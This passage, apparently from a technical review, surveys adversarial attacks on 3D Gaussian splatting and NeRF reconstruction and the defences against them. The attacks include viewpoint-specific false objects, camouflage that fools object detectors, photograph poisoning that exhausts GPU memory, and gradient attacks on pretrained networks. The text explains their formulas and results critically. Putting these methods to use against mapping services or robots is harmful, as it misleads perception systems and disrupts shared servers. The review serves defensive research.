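| Mip-NeRF 360 | StealthAttack | 30.6 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | GaussTrap | 37.7 | 27.9 | 26.0 |
| Tanks and Temples | StealthAttack | 24.5 | 9.6 | 23.0 |
| Tanks and Temples | GaussTrap | 39.8 | 38.2 | 22.9 |

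The synthetic result is the strongest evidence of a convincing illusion because the false picture replaces the whole view. In the real scenes, the false pictures keep most of the true view and add a speed-limit sign, a pedestrian or a vehicle, so a score for the entire picture is a weaker measure of the added object. At ordinary test views, GaussTrap has a small advantage in the real scenes and none on Tanks and Temples.

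The comparison doesn't include clean splat scenes, so it doesn't show how much the attack harms the rest of the scene. On the Mip-NeRF 360 collection, the clean scenes in Kerbl's original tests scored about 1.3 decibels higher than the poisoned ones.

The illusion fades gradually as the camera moves away from the target viewpoint. On Mip-NeRF 360, the match with an unaltered scene rose from 17.8 decibels at 1 degree from the target to 20.7 at 3 degrees and 22.4 at 4 degrees. An inspector would probably notice something wrong within a few degrees of the target, even without finding the exact viewpoint. Hong and colleagues note that the attack weakens when the target is heavily obstructed or far from the photographed route.

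Their evidence for the role of density control is mixed. Letting the software add splats for longer improved the attack, but a poisoned scene contained about 727,000 splats, compared with 973,000 in the clean one. The team attribute the difference to the removal of redundant background splats. The false picture still scored 35.9 decibels after they deleted the densest 5 per cent of splat clusters, which should have damaged it badly if it depended on a dense cloud of splats.

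After filtering, the neighbouring views scored only 19.5 decibels, a result the paper doesn't discuss. The team may have filtered the scenes with the "Starry" picture, since the other scores nearly match. The neighbouring views in those scenes had scored 31.2 decibels before filtering. If so, the deleted clusters mostly helped to hide the illusion from the side, and an inspector could try deleting dense clusters and looking for places where the image quality drops sharply.

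Two other defences also left the illusion in place. Removing the 40 per cent of splats with the lowest importance or visibility lowered the false picture's score only to about 30.5 decibels. Training for another 1,000 steps on clean photographs didn't remove the illusion, and lowered PSNR at the test views from 28.0 to 25.5. This second test is weak because someone who has the clean photographs can discard the suspect file and fit a new scene, which took the team about 17 minutes.

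### Objects that change with the viewing angle

A simpler attack, called CLOAK, replaces many training photographs instead of one. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to make a car look ordinary from the street and like a piece of road from above. The attacker needs access only to the training photographs, not to the fitting software, the finished scene or the detector later run on it.

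The team rendered a computer model of a car from 210 angles. The car had its normal paint in 110 pictures, a road texture in 80 taken from overhead, and a stop-sign texture in 20 taken from behind. They fitted an ordinary splat scene to all 210 pictures. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

CLOAK's 78 misses out of 80 lack a proper baseline, which matters because detectors often miss ordinary cars from above. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same team's larger study of the attack under a new name, provides one. It tested six detectors on 160 overhead views that had not been used for fitting, and YOLOv8 found the unaltered car in only 50 of them. The CLOAK figure therefore overstates what the camouflage added.

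The larger study counts only views in which the detector had found the unaltered object. Its success rate is the share of those views in which the camouflage made the detector miss or misclassify the object.

| Detector | Overhead views with the plain car found | Car as road | Car as grass | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as football | Scanned model car as road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 126 of 160 | 11% | 43% | 48% | 20% | 19% |
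| YOLOv5 | 119 of 160 | 31% | 65% | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| YOLOv8 | 50 of 160 | 100% | 98% | 58% | 48% | 59% |
| YOLOv11 | 92 of 160 | 82% | 58% | 63% | 52% | 38% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 of 160 | 89% | 88% | 84% | 47% | 99% |
| DETR | 57 of 160 | 42% | 75% | 54% | 38% | 69% |

The attack works on detectors of quite different designs, but YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, which found the plain car most often, were also the hardest to fool with the road texture. Hull and colleagues report that the camouflage becomes more effective with height, since the drop in detection score grew from 0.185 at 12 metres to 0.363 at 30. The relative drop hardly changed, at 85 per cent from 12 metres and 83 per cent from 30, because detectors did better on the plain car from higher up.

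The last column is less of a real-world test than the paper's wording suggests. The team painted one of two identical model cars with road camouflage, scanned both with a phone app and turned the scans into digital meshes. They rendered the plain car from ground level and the painted one from above, then fitted splats to the combined images. No physical car changed its appearance, and the team ran the detectors on renderings of the splat scene. A drone with a live camera would still record the real car. The attack matters where software relies on the stored scene, for instance to label a map or train another detector.

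### How much of the camouflage is view-dependent colour

The two papers attribute the camouflage to spherical harmonics, but one of the team's tests suggests a different cause for the car. The team repeated the grass attack with fewer directional coefficients and measured average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1. At order 0, each splat has the same colour from every direction.

| Detector | Plain car | Grass, order 2 | Grass, order 1 | Grass, order 0 |
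|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

View-dependent colour isn't necessary for the attack, which remained almost as effective without it, although DETR recovered a little. The attack probably works because a street-level camera can't see the roof of a car, so the software can paint the roof green without conflicting with any photograph taken from the street. A textured mesh built from the same photographs could contain the same false roof.

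The stop sign would be a better test of view-dependent colour. Cameras to the side and in front both see its face, but the clock or football appears only within about 30 degrees of the front. A splat with one fixed colour can't match both sets of photographs, although the software might use separate layers of splats for the two directions. The team didn't repeat the stop-sign attack at order 0.

The attack requires a consistent false appearance across a range of angles, and CLOAK altered 100 of its 210 pictures. A contractor who supplies all the aerial photographs for a city model could do this.

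### Editing splats after fitting

DAGGER, the second attack in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, starts from a finished scene and needs no photographs. The attacker must be able to change the scene file and must know the detector's weights. Rendering is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to any splat affects the detector's output, and repeat the step

Θₜ₊₁ = Π(Θₜ + η ∇ℓ(M(R(G)), y))

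Θ stands for the chosen splat parameters, R(G) for the rendered scene, M for the detector, y for the correct label, ℓ for the detector's error and η for the step size. The projection Π pulls the parameters back whenever they move more than ε from their original values. To make the detector report a particular wrong object, the attacker instead reduces the detector's error for that object's label.

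Hull and colleagues changed only the colour coefficients of the target object's splats. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70 per cent confidence. Other edits made it label the car as an elephant or a stop sign, and a stop sign as a television, a train or a bird. The researchers present these as examples and give no success rate over many scenes. They set ε to 5.0, but this limits the combined change to all the chosen coefficients, not the change to any pixel, so it doesn't show how visible the edit is.

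Explicit storage made this attack easier because the researchers could identify the splats that belonged to the car and keep the rest fixed. A NeRF has no set of weights that represents only the car.

Someone can also add objects to a finished scene and make them visible only from certain viewpoints. *Seeing a Watermark through Insects* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a watermarking method that places a small letter at the end of a tapered tunnel made of splats. A camera looking straight into the tunnel shows the letter, and the walls block it from the side. Software then adjusts the colours of the walls to blend with whatever is behind them.

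Chen and colleagues designed their method to help owners prove that a scene is theirs. It leaves the original splats unchanged and needs no source photographs. In tests on four datasets, a hidden letter A was recognisable in 91 to 100 per cent of target views and in at most 3.75 per cent of others. The method's search favours nearly empty corners of the picture, so the results don't show that a fake pedestrian in the middle of a road would be as easy to hide.

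### False geometry and false colour

These attacks can create false geometry, where the reconstructed scene contains matter that does not exist, or false colour, where a real surface has the wrong appearance. Either can produce the same picture, but different checks detect them.

Depth is the clearest way to tell them apart. The sum that blends splat colours can also blend their distances from the camera:

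D = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ, the distance to splat i, takes the place of its colour. Suppose a false sign with an opacity of 0.95 floats 2 metres from the camera, in front of a solid wall at 10 metres. The depth comes out as 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4 metres. A laser scanner would measure 10 metres, so the discrepancy is obvious. If the attacker paints the sign onto the wall, both methods give 10 metres and the check finds nothing.

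Moving the camera also helps distinguish a floating sign from one painted on the wall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways step of half a metre shifts the floating sign by 250 pixels and the wall by 50. A painted sign moves with the wall, although it may fade or change colour.

Stray splats near a camera can also appear without an attack. *Gaussian in the Dark* (2024) finds them in scenes built from dark photographs with inconsistent brightness, and suggests that they settle close to the camera because they disturb the other views least there. The paper reduces the signal that makes these splats multiply. *StableGS* (2025) reports that a colour-based loss can't guarantee their removal, but adding depth to the loss greatly reduces their influence. Both measures look promising against StealthAttack's planted points, but the attack papers test neither.

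Detecting false colour requires different evidence. An inspector can set the directional coefficients to zero and compare the renderings before and after, which should reveal a sign that exists only in those coefficients. The check would raise false alarms, because shiny surfaces such as the shop window would also change. It would miss ComplicitSplat's green roof, whose false colour remains without any directional coefficients. An aerial photograph from an independent source would reveal the roof's false colour.

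| Attack | What the attacker must control | Probable kind of falsehood | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthAttack | One photograph and the initial point cloud; also training for the noise | Geometry | Depth from a laser scan |
| GaussTrap | The whole training process | Geometry, perhaps with false colour | A new scene fitted to trusted photographs |
| CLOAK and ComplicitSplat | Many photographs from chosen angles | Colour | Independent photographs from those angles |
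| DAGGER | The scene file and knowledge of the detector | Colour | Comparison with a trusted copy of the file |

No study has tested the checks in the last column against these attacks. GaussTrap is the hardest to classify because Hong's team did not separate the splats' positions from their directional colours.

### Whether a list of splats makes the search easier

Explicit storage makes changes much easier to locate when a trusted copy of the scene exists. DAGGER changes only the splats of one object, so comparing the two files would list exactly those splats, and an inspector would need to examine only one car. The tunnel around a watermark would appear as a block of new entries. Comparing two NeRF files would reveal only that something had changed.

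Without such a copy, the advantage mostly disappears, because a planted splat has a position, size and colour like any other. The total count can also mislead an inspector who expects added objects to increase it. GaussTrap's scenes had a quarter fewer splats than clean ones, and StealthAttack's noise cut the number by 88 per cent. A drop that large would look suspicious to someone who knew the scene's normal splat count, but StealthAttack can omit the noise and still succeed in most scenes.

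Automated tools don't yet detect such tampering reliably. Bui-Huynh and colleagues ran three detectors on finished splats. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.68 for StealthAttack, and none did better than chance on a watermark hidden in the colour coefficients.

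## Attacks that exhaust memory and training time

An attacker can also make a scene take too much memory and time to build. Splatting software uses adaptive density control, which adds splats until the model matches the detail in the photographs. With ordinary photographs, it needs about 1.5 million splats for one well-known test scene of a room and 5.7 million for one of a garden. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited this flexibility in *Poison-splat*, which they describe as the first attack on Gaussian splatting. When they slightly altered the photographs of the room, the same software with the same settings produced 7.1 million splats and took almost twice as long.

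### How altered photographs multiply the splats

Fine speckle on a blank wall makes the software replace one large splat with many small ones. Poison-splat adds such speckle by solving a problem with two levels:

maximise C(G*) by altering the photographs D,

where G* is the scene G that minimises L(G, D)

L is the ordinary fitting loss, and C measures the resources that fitting uses. The victim solves the inner problem during normal fitting, while the attacker tries to solve the outer one. Solving the outer problem exactly is impractical because the attacker would have to fit a whole scene to test each small change. The steps that add and delete splats also have no gradient.

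Lu and colleagues therefore use two stand-ins. The first is the number of splats, which rose with memory use and training time in their measurements. The second is total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from two of its neighbours:

S = Σ √(|V(i+1, j) − V(i, j)|² + |V(i, j+1) − V(i, j)|²)

V(i, j) is the colour of the pixel at position (i, j). A grey wall with every pixel at 128, on a scale of 0 to 255, has a total variation of zero. Replacing the grey with a checkerboard of 112 and 144 changes each pixel by only 16 but makes it differ from its neighbours by 32.

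The attacker fits a surrogate model, a private splat scene that stands in for the victim's. Raising the variation of each photograph separately works less well, because the patterns are inconsistent between viewpoints and no set of splats can reproduce them all. In each round, the attack software renders the surrogate from one camera, raises the variation of the picture in small steps, and then clips every pixel to within the budget ε of the original photograph. It trains the surrogate on the result for one step. The speckle gradually becomes part of the surrogate's surfaces, so it also appears in later renderings from other angles. The attacker uploads the finished pictures and needs no access to the server.

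### Typical and extreme costs

The main tests used a budget of 16 on the 255-point scale, and the altered pictures had a PSNR of roughly 26 to 28 decibels against the originals. In other tests with no limit, the pictures had a PSNR of only 4 to 8 decibels and looked like a tangle of lines, so anyone who opened one would notice the tampering.

Each cell below gives the result for clean photographs, then for a budget of 16, then for unlimited changes.

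| Scene | Splats (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | Training time (minutes) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palace | 0.71 / 0.70 / 2.76 | 8,980 / 8,372 / 14,065 | 14.3 / 14.5 / 20.1 | 185 / 186 / 84 |
| Playground | 2.31 / 4.31 / 10.31 | 8,717 / 13,032 / 27,304 | 15.2 / 21.8 / 38.8 | 151 / 87 / 39 |
| Garden | 5.68 / 7.70 / 21.53 | 17,561 / 23,115 / 52,140 | 33.2 / 40.8 / 83.8 | 81 / 54 / 17 |
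| Room | 1.51 / 7.13 / 16.02 | 12,316 / 46,238 / 57,540 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 76.3 | 154 / 35 / 17 |
| Hot dog (synthetic) | 0.19 / 1.15 / 4.27 | 3,336 / 29,747 / 47,859 | 8.6 / 17.4 / 38.9 | 443 / 69 / 29 |
| Ship (synthetic) | 0.27 / 1.07 / 4.32 | 3,692 / 16,666 / 80,956 | 8.9 / 16.1 / 44.1 | 326 / 87 / 24 |

The room and the hot dog are extreme cases. Across the 38 scenes that Lu's team tested with a budget of 16, the median scene needed about 1.5 times its normal memory and 1.4 times its normal training time. Nine scenes needed at least twice their normal memory, and the palace needed slightly less than usual.

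In the Mip-NeRF 360 collection, the attack multiplied the number of splats by 3.5 to 4.8 in the four indoor scenes, but only by 1.4 to 2.1 in the five outdoor ones. This is likely because rooms have more blank surface to add noise to, whereas a garden already has fine detail almost everywhere.

### Would a 24-gigabyte card run out?

Common high-end graphics cards have 24 gigabytes (24,576 megabytes) of memory. The room scene peaked at 12,316 megabytes when clean, about half of that, and at 46,238 megabytes when poisoned, 1.88 times the card's capacity. With a budget of 8, the poisoned scene peaked at 19,542 megabytes, which would fit. To exceed the card's memory, the attacker also has to control most of the photographs. With a budget of 16, the scene peaked at 18,760 megabytes when 60 per cent of them were poisoned and at 28,166 megabytes when 80 per cent were.

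By this measure, five of the 38 scenes exceeded 24 gigabytes when changes were limited to a budget of 16, and 23 did when changes were unlimited. However, Lu and colleagues measured these peaks on an 80-gigabyte card, and fitting might still have finished on a smaller one. The splats account for little of the total. At 59 numbers per splat and four bytes per number, 7.13 million splats take up 1.7 gigabytes. Fitting should need about four times that, including gradients and running averages. The rest is probably working memory for drawing overlapping splats and memory the software has reserved but no longer needs.

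Later measurements support this explanation. *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the unlimited attack on a toy bulldozer using a 48-gigabyte card. Memory use peaked at 47,811 megabytes, compared with 78,852 in Lu's test, although the scenes had nearly the same number of splats (4.1 million and 4.2 million). *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured 31,902 megabytes for the poisoned room. That is still more than a 24-gigabyte card can hold, but neither paper reports a run on one.

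Lu's team did observe crashes when they ran Mip-Splatting, a splat variant the attack wasn't designed for, on their poisoned pictures. It ran out of memory on a bicycle scene with a budget of 16, and on every Mip-NeRF 360 scene with unlimited changes. But the clean bicycle scene had already nearly filled the 80-gigabyte card, because one calculation in the code that adds splats uses a lot of memory. Scaffold-GS, another variant, produced 3.7 times as many splats for the poisoned room but used only 5 per cent more memory. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the software is written.

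### The price of capping or smoothing

An operator could cap the number of splats. For the poisoned room, a cap of 5 million kept peak memory at 23,642 megabytes, just within 24 gigabytes, but PSNR fell from 29.1 to 24.5 decibels. With a cap of 2 million, PSNR fell to 19.0 decibels. The software can't distinguish speckle from real detail, so it adds splats for both until it reaches the cap.

No single cap suits every scene. A limit of 6 million splats left the room at 28.0 decibels but the poisoned bicycle scene at 20.3, since the bicycle needs 5.8 million even without an attack. Lu and colleagues conclude that a cap isn't an adequate defence. Their case is weaker if the attackers upload their own photographs, because then only the attackers receive a poor scene and the server keeps running. A cap harms honest users if their scenes need more splats than it allows, or if someone has tampered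 with their pictures.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. This flattens the checkerboard, but it also blurs wires, railings and lettering. Lu's team found that smoothing clean pictures of a synthetic chair lowered PSNR from 36.9 to about 25 decibels. *RemedyGS* reports similar losses for synthetic objects, but losses of only 0.3 decibels for a real scene with a bonsai and 0.5 for a kitchen. On poisoned Mip-NeRF 360 photographs, smoothing cut average peak memory from 23,961 to 9,083 megabytes and raised PSNR from 24.7 to 26.4 decibels. Smoothing may therefore be a better defence for photographs of real places than the chair results suggest.

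### Three more selective defences

RemedyGS tries to clean only the poisoned photographs. A small neural network flags suspicious photographs by their local texture, and a second network, the purifier, tries to restore the originals. The researchers trained both on about a million pairs of clean and poisoned photographs from 320 scenes, using Poison-splat to make the poisoned ones. During the purifier's training, a third network tried to tell the purifier's output from clean photographs, which discouraged blurry results.

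*RemedyGS* reports that its defence cut average peak memory on Mip-NeRF 360 from 23,961 to 10,630 megabytes, below the 12,136 needed for clean photographs. PSNR rose from 24.7 to 27.3 decibels, close to the clean score of 27.5. The detector classified 94 to 99 per cent of pictures correctly, depending on the collection. Leaving a tenth of the poisoned pictures in the room scene untreated hardly changed memory use, so missed detections did little harm. False alarms lowered PSNR by 1.1 decibels on a clean synthetic plant scene but not on three other clean scenes.

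Chen and colleagues leave the photographs alone and change the fitting. Every 100 steps, their software deletes the 3 to 5 per cent of splats with the lowest scores. A splat's score is the number of camera rays that hit it, multiplied by a weight:

W = (1 − exp(−2π² t² σ²))²

σ is the splat's width in its thinnest direction, and t is a fixed frequency, set to 8. A splat 0.05 units thick gets a weight of 0.92, and one 0.01 units thick gets 0.014, so thin splats that few rays hit are the first to go. A flat splat on a real wall is also thin in one direction, and only its number of hits protects it. The team also penalises renderings whose fine detail runs mostly in a few directions, because they found that natural detail is more even.

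This method cut average peak memory on Mip-NeRF 360 from 24,445 to 11,491 megabytes and raised the bonsai's PSNR from 27.1 to 29.1 decibels. It is much less selective than its description suggests, since it also removed 45 to 77 per cent of the splats from clean scenes. Chen's team still describe the quality of those scenes as competitive. When attackers could make unlimited changes, three synthetic objects still needed 28,518 to 32,090 megabytes.

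DefenseSplat filters every photograph with a wavelet transform, which splits it into a half-size version and three layers of fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. It then sets the three layers to zero and rebuilds the photograph. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average, which turns the checkerboard of 112 and 144 back into plain grey. Qiao and colleagues chose this filter after finding that the attack disrupts fine detail most. On Mip-NeRF 360, the attack lowered the share of keypoints that matched between views by about 20 per cent in the fine layers, but by only 5 per cent in the half-size version. DefenseSplat also penalises long, thin splats during fitting. Together, the two measures cut average peak memory from 20,965 to 11,400 megabytes and raised PSNR from 25.2 to 27.5 decibels.

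All three teams present their defence as a first, and none tested it against the other two. The poisoned room allows a rough comparison.

| Defence | Peak memory without it | Peak memory with it | Effect on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RemedyGS* | 47,721 MB | 10,965 MB | No loss in three scenes, 1.1 dB in a fourth |
| Chen and colleagues | 45,749 MB | 14,626 MB | 45 to 77 per cent fewer splats |
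| Qiao and colleagues | 31,902 MB | 12,428 MB | Average loss of 0.3, 0.7 or 3.0 dB, depending on the collection |

### Attackers who know the defence

The RemedyGS researchers also tested what they call an adaptive attack, which adds a term to the attacker's goal:

maximise S(poisoned) + β I(clean; poisoned)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much the poisoned pictures reveal about the clean ones, and β is its weight. The extra term keeps the poisoned pictures close to the clean ones, but the attack doesn't use the detector or the purifier. An attacker with copies of both networks could search directly for speckle that the detector misses or the purifier fails to remove. The test also covered only two synthetic objects, the chair and the plant, and the attack barely increased the plant's splat count.

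Even in this mild test, the defence did not preserve image quality. It kept the chair's memory use within 6 per cent of normal, but the rendered images' structural similarity to the true pictures (where 1 means identical) was only 0.51 to 0.62, compared with 0.97 under the ordinary attack.

Qiao and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the same two objects for 36,000 steps. With β set to 1, their filter reduced the chair's peak memory from 6,052 to 2,338 megabytes. PSNR rose only from 30.1 to 30.3 decibels, compared with 39.1 for a clean chair. An attacker who knew about this filter could try coarser speckle that survives in the half-size picture, though the team didn't test that. Chen's main experiments vary the attack's strength and the victim's software, but don't include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

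The attack has changed little since 2024. Qiao's team counted only one main attack of this kind, plus an adaptive variant, so the evidence for all three defences comes from essentially one way of making speckle.

### Shared servers and robots

Lu and colleagues have in mind companies such as KIRI and Polycam, which build scenes from customers' photographs. They tested their attack on a single graphics card, so any effect on other customers is an inference. If several jobs share a card without separate memory limits, one poisoned upload could crash them all. With a limit on each job, the attacker would probably crash only their own job, and the main harm would be longer training times.

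Clean uploads can need as much memory as poisoned ones. The clean garden scene used more memory than 29 of the 38 scenes poisoned with a budget of 16, so a service has to allow for such loads anyway. Poisoned uploads are harder to plan for, because a small object that seems to need little memory may need nine times its usual amount. They can also take the attacker less computing time than the victim. Preparing the unlimited version of the room scene took about 42 minutes, while the victim's training took 76 minutes, and the attacker can upload the same pictures repeatedly.

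These experiments used camera poses from the clean photographs, but a service that receives only photographs would have to estimate the poses from the poisoned ones. The speckle disrupts keypoint matching, so some photographs might drop out of the reconstruction, and it isn't clear whether the job would then need more or less memory and training time.

The threat is more speculative for a robot that builds a splat map as it drives. Poison-splat needs the photographs in advance and must alter most of them, while a robot processes images as they arrive. An attacker could instead add a physical speckle pattern to the building, such as finely patterned wallpaper. The pattern would look consistent from every angle without a surrogate model, but it would blur with distance, and none of these four papers tests it. A robot usually has less memory than a server and can't move the job to a larger machine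 as easily. Capping the number of splats therefore seems more sensible on a robot than on a server, since a blurry map is probably safer than one that stops updating.

### Why a fixed-size NeRF does not grow

Speckled photographs can't add weights to a NeRF, and each training step in the original design processes a set number of rays, so memory and training time should stay almost constant. Lu and colleagues base this comparison on how the two methods work and didn't run their attack on a NeRF. Some faster NeRFs skip empty space, so their training time might still vary with the photographs.

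A fixed-size network has the same drawback as a cap on splats. It has to represent the speckle with weights that it could otherwise use for real detail, so the attack would probably reduce quality instead of increasing memory use and training time. The vulnerability comes from adaptive density control, not from explicit storage, since explicit models can also have a size limit. A capped splat scene is still a list of ellipsoids, and an occupancy grid with a fixed number of cells takes up the same memory whatever the photographs show.

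## Small image changes that defeat pretrained reconstruction networks

A pretrained reconstruction network uses the same weights for every place and skips the per-scene fitting that Poison-splat slows down. An attacker who has those weights can calculate how each pixel affects the scene, then change many pixels slightly so that the effects add up. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on DepthSplat, a network that builds a splat scene from two photographs. Changing pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 reduced the average PSNR of the renderings from 21.1 to 6.8 decibels.

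### From an error in the picture back to the pixels

Suppose a network f turns photographs I into a scene G, a renderer draws a picture R of that scene, and L measures the error in the picture. The chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the error:

∂L/∂I = ∂L/∂R · ∂R/∂G · ∂G/∂I

An attacker can compute all three factors because the network and the renderer consist of differentiable operations. Developers train the network in much the same way, but they hold the photographs fixed and adjust the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the photographs:

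maximise L(R(f(I + δ)), Y), with |δₚ| ≤ ε for every pixel value p

Here δ is the change to the photographs, Y is the picture that the network should have produced, and ε is the perturbation budget. The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

Iₜ₊₁ = Π(Iₜ + η sign(∇L))

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, η is the step size, and Π resets any pixel that has moved more than ε to the limit. With ε = 8 and η = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so Π resets it to 128.

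Such small changes can cause large errors because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If each had the same small influence on the error, changing every number in the direction that increases the error would have about 443 times the typical effect of changing them by the same amount in random directions, because random effects mostly cancel out. Random noise is therefore a poor test of whether a network can withstand an attack.

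With a pretrained network, computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and the attack on DepthSplat needed only 50 steps. A NeRF is fitted separately to each scene, so each pixel affects the result only through thousands of training steps. This is why Wu and colleagues needed about six hours per scene to attack NeRFs by deforming photographs.

### The first attacks

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *NeRFool*, attacked generalizable NeRFs, which apply one trained network to many scenes. In IBRNet, their main target, the software projects each point on a ray into several nearby photographs, called source views, and collects image features there. The network then computes

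f: (x, d, e) → (c, σ)

This is the standard NeRF mapping from position x and direction d to colour c and density σ, with the image features e as an extra input. The weights hold general rules for reconstruction, and the photographs provide the information about a particular street.

The attack maximises the difference between the network's rendering from altered photographs and its rendering from clean ones, so the attacker doesn't need a true photograph from the target viewpoint. With changes limited to 8 on the 255-point pixel scale, the attack lowered IBRNet's average PSNR on LLFF, a standard collection of eight real scenes, from 23.7 to 13.3 decibels. The PSNR of two other networks also fell, from 23.7 to 14.3 for GNT and from 23.2 to 16.6 for MVSNeRF.

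To locate the damage, Fu's team combined the density from attacked photographs with the colours from clean ones, and vice versa. In a scene of a room, IBRNet scored 28.7 decibels without an attack, 26.7 with only the colours attacked and 17.6 with only the density attacked. The attack had mostly damaged the shape of the scene, which matters more to a robot than its colours. IBRNet's colours probably held up because the network blends them from the source photographs instead of generating them from scratch. MVSNeRF generates its colours, and the damage from the two attacks was closer in size.

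These changes worked on one target viewpoint at a time. With the same changes, IBRNet still scored 23.4 decibels at other viewpoints. An improved version, NeRFool+, optimised the changes over many viewpoints between the known cameras and also maximised the depth error. A single set of altered photographs then lowered the average score over many viewpoints to about 13.7 decibels.

Fu and colleagues conclude that using more source photographs makes a network more vulnerable, but their evidence is mixed. When the network used ten photographs instead of four, PSNR under attack on LLFF fell from 13.3 to 12.9 decibels, but structural similarity improved from 0.53 to 0.60. These tests also did not cover whether a few unaltered photographs would help, because the attacker altered every one.

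Later that year, Horváth and Józsa (2023) tested that in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*. They also aimed for a believable false scene instead of a ruined one. They edited an IBRNet rendering by hand, then adjusted the source photographs until the network's rendering resembled the edited picture. They used this method to reshape a fern, remove orchids and add an object to a room. The budget for changes to the photographs was 0.01, apparently on a scale of 0 to 1, which would be about 2.6 on the 255-point scale.

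The table shows how closely IBRNet's output matched the edited picture when the network used ten source photographs. Each patch was 20 by 20 pixels, and the attacker could change its pixels freely.

| Photographs altered | Small changes everywhere | One patch in each altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 19.8 dB | 18.4 dB |
| 4 of 10 | 21.8 dB | 21.6 dB |
| 10 of 10 | 24.7 dB | 24.3 dB |

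By the researchers' rule of thumb, altering two of the ten photographs failed, altering four gave an intermediate result, and altering all ten succeeded. Someone who contributes one photograph in ten to a shared collection would therefore have little control over the result. The researchers measured only the rendered image, not its depth, so an object that looked convincing in IBRNet's renderings may not have had a convincing shape.

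### A limit on total change

NeRFool limits each pixel value separately. In 2025, Meng, Manicke and colleagues, in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*, proposed IL2-NeRF, which is meant to limit the total change to a photograph:

√(Σ δₚ²) ≤ ε

The same value of ε sets a very different limit under this formula. A photograph of 1,000 by 750 pixels contains 2.25 million colour values. Changing each one by 8 satisfies NeRFool's limit, but the total change by this formula is 12,000. A total limit of 256, spread evenly, would allow each value to change by only 0.17, which rounding would erase when the picture was saved with whole-number colours. An attacker could instead change 1,024 values by 8 each and leave the rest alone.

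Meng's team raised IL2-NeRF's limit on total change until the damage matched NeRFool's. In their tests on IBRNet and the LLFF scenes, NeRFool reduced PSNR to 12.6 decibels. IL2-NeRF reduced it to 21.9 with a limit of 8, 15.9 with 64 and 12.2 with 256. The team argues that even the largest of these limits allows smaller changes to individual pixels than NeRFool does.

The published algorithm doesn't support that argument, because each step ends by clipping every pixel's change to between −ε and ε, which is again a limit per pixel. On the 255-point scale, a limit of 256 would restrict nothing. Meng and colleagues also don't report how much the source photographs changed, since their table of distances compares those photographs with the network's output. The experiments confirm that IBRNet and GNT are easy to disrupt, but not that IL2-NeRF disrupts them with changes that are harder to see.

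### Networks that produce splats

AdvSplat applied PGD to three newer networks, DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat, which produce an explicit list of splats from two photographs. Only DepthSplat requires known camera poses. The attack compares renderings at the two input viewpoints with the input photographs, so it needs no other pictures of the scene.

On RealEstate10K, a collection of videos of homes, all three networks failed badly when the attacker had their weights. On DL3DV, which covers more varied places, the damage was similar for DepthSplat, which fell from 22.2 to 6.5 decibels, but milder for NoPoSplat (21.9 to 11.4) and AnySplat (19.3 to 14.4).

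For the two networks that work without poses, part of this loss may come from a shift in the scene's coordinates. Qiao and colleagues show renderings of the scene from a clearly different viewpoint than the one requested. Such a shift lowers PSNR sharply even if the room is intact. A robot that used the scene to locate itself would also misjudge its position, although realigning the scene with a few known landmarks might fix the problem.

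An attacker usually can't see the weights of a commercial service, so the team also developed two attacks that need only its output. Both use the discrete cosine transform to describe each block of 8 by 8 pixels in a photograph as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. They then search for harmful changes among only the nine coarsest patterns. For a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, this cuts the search from 196,608 numbers to 27,648.

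One version estimates the gradient. It adds a random mixture of coarse patterns uₘ to the photographs, subtracts the same mixture from another copy, and compares the errors:

∇L ≈ (1 / 2Mσ) Σ (Lₘ⁺ − Lₘ⁻) uₘ

M is the number of random mixtures, σ is their strength, and Lₘ⁺ and Lₘ⁻ are the two errors. If adding a mixture does more harm than subtracting it, the estimate moves in that mixture's direction. The other version uses no gradient. It tries a batch of random changes, keeps the more harmful half, and draws the next batch near those.

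The table compares the results on RealEstate10K using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. A higher score means the rendering looks less like the true photograph.

| Network | Clean | With the weights | Estimated gradient | Without a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.514 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.692 | 0.417 | 0.549 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.561 |

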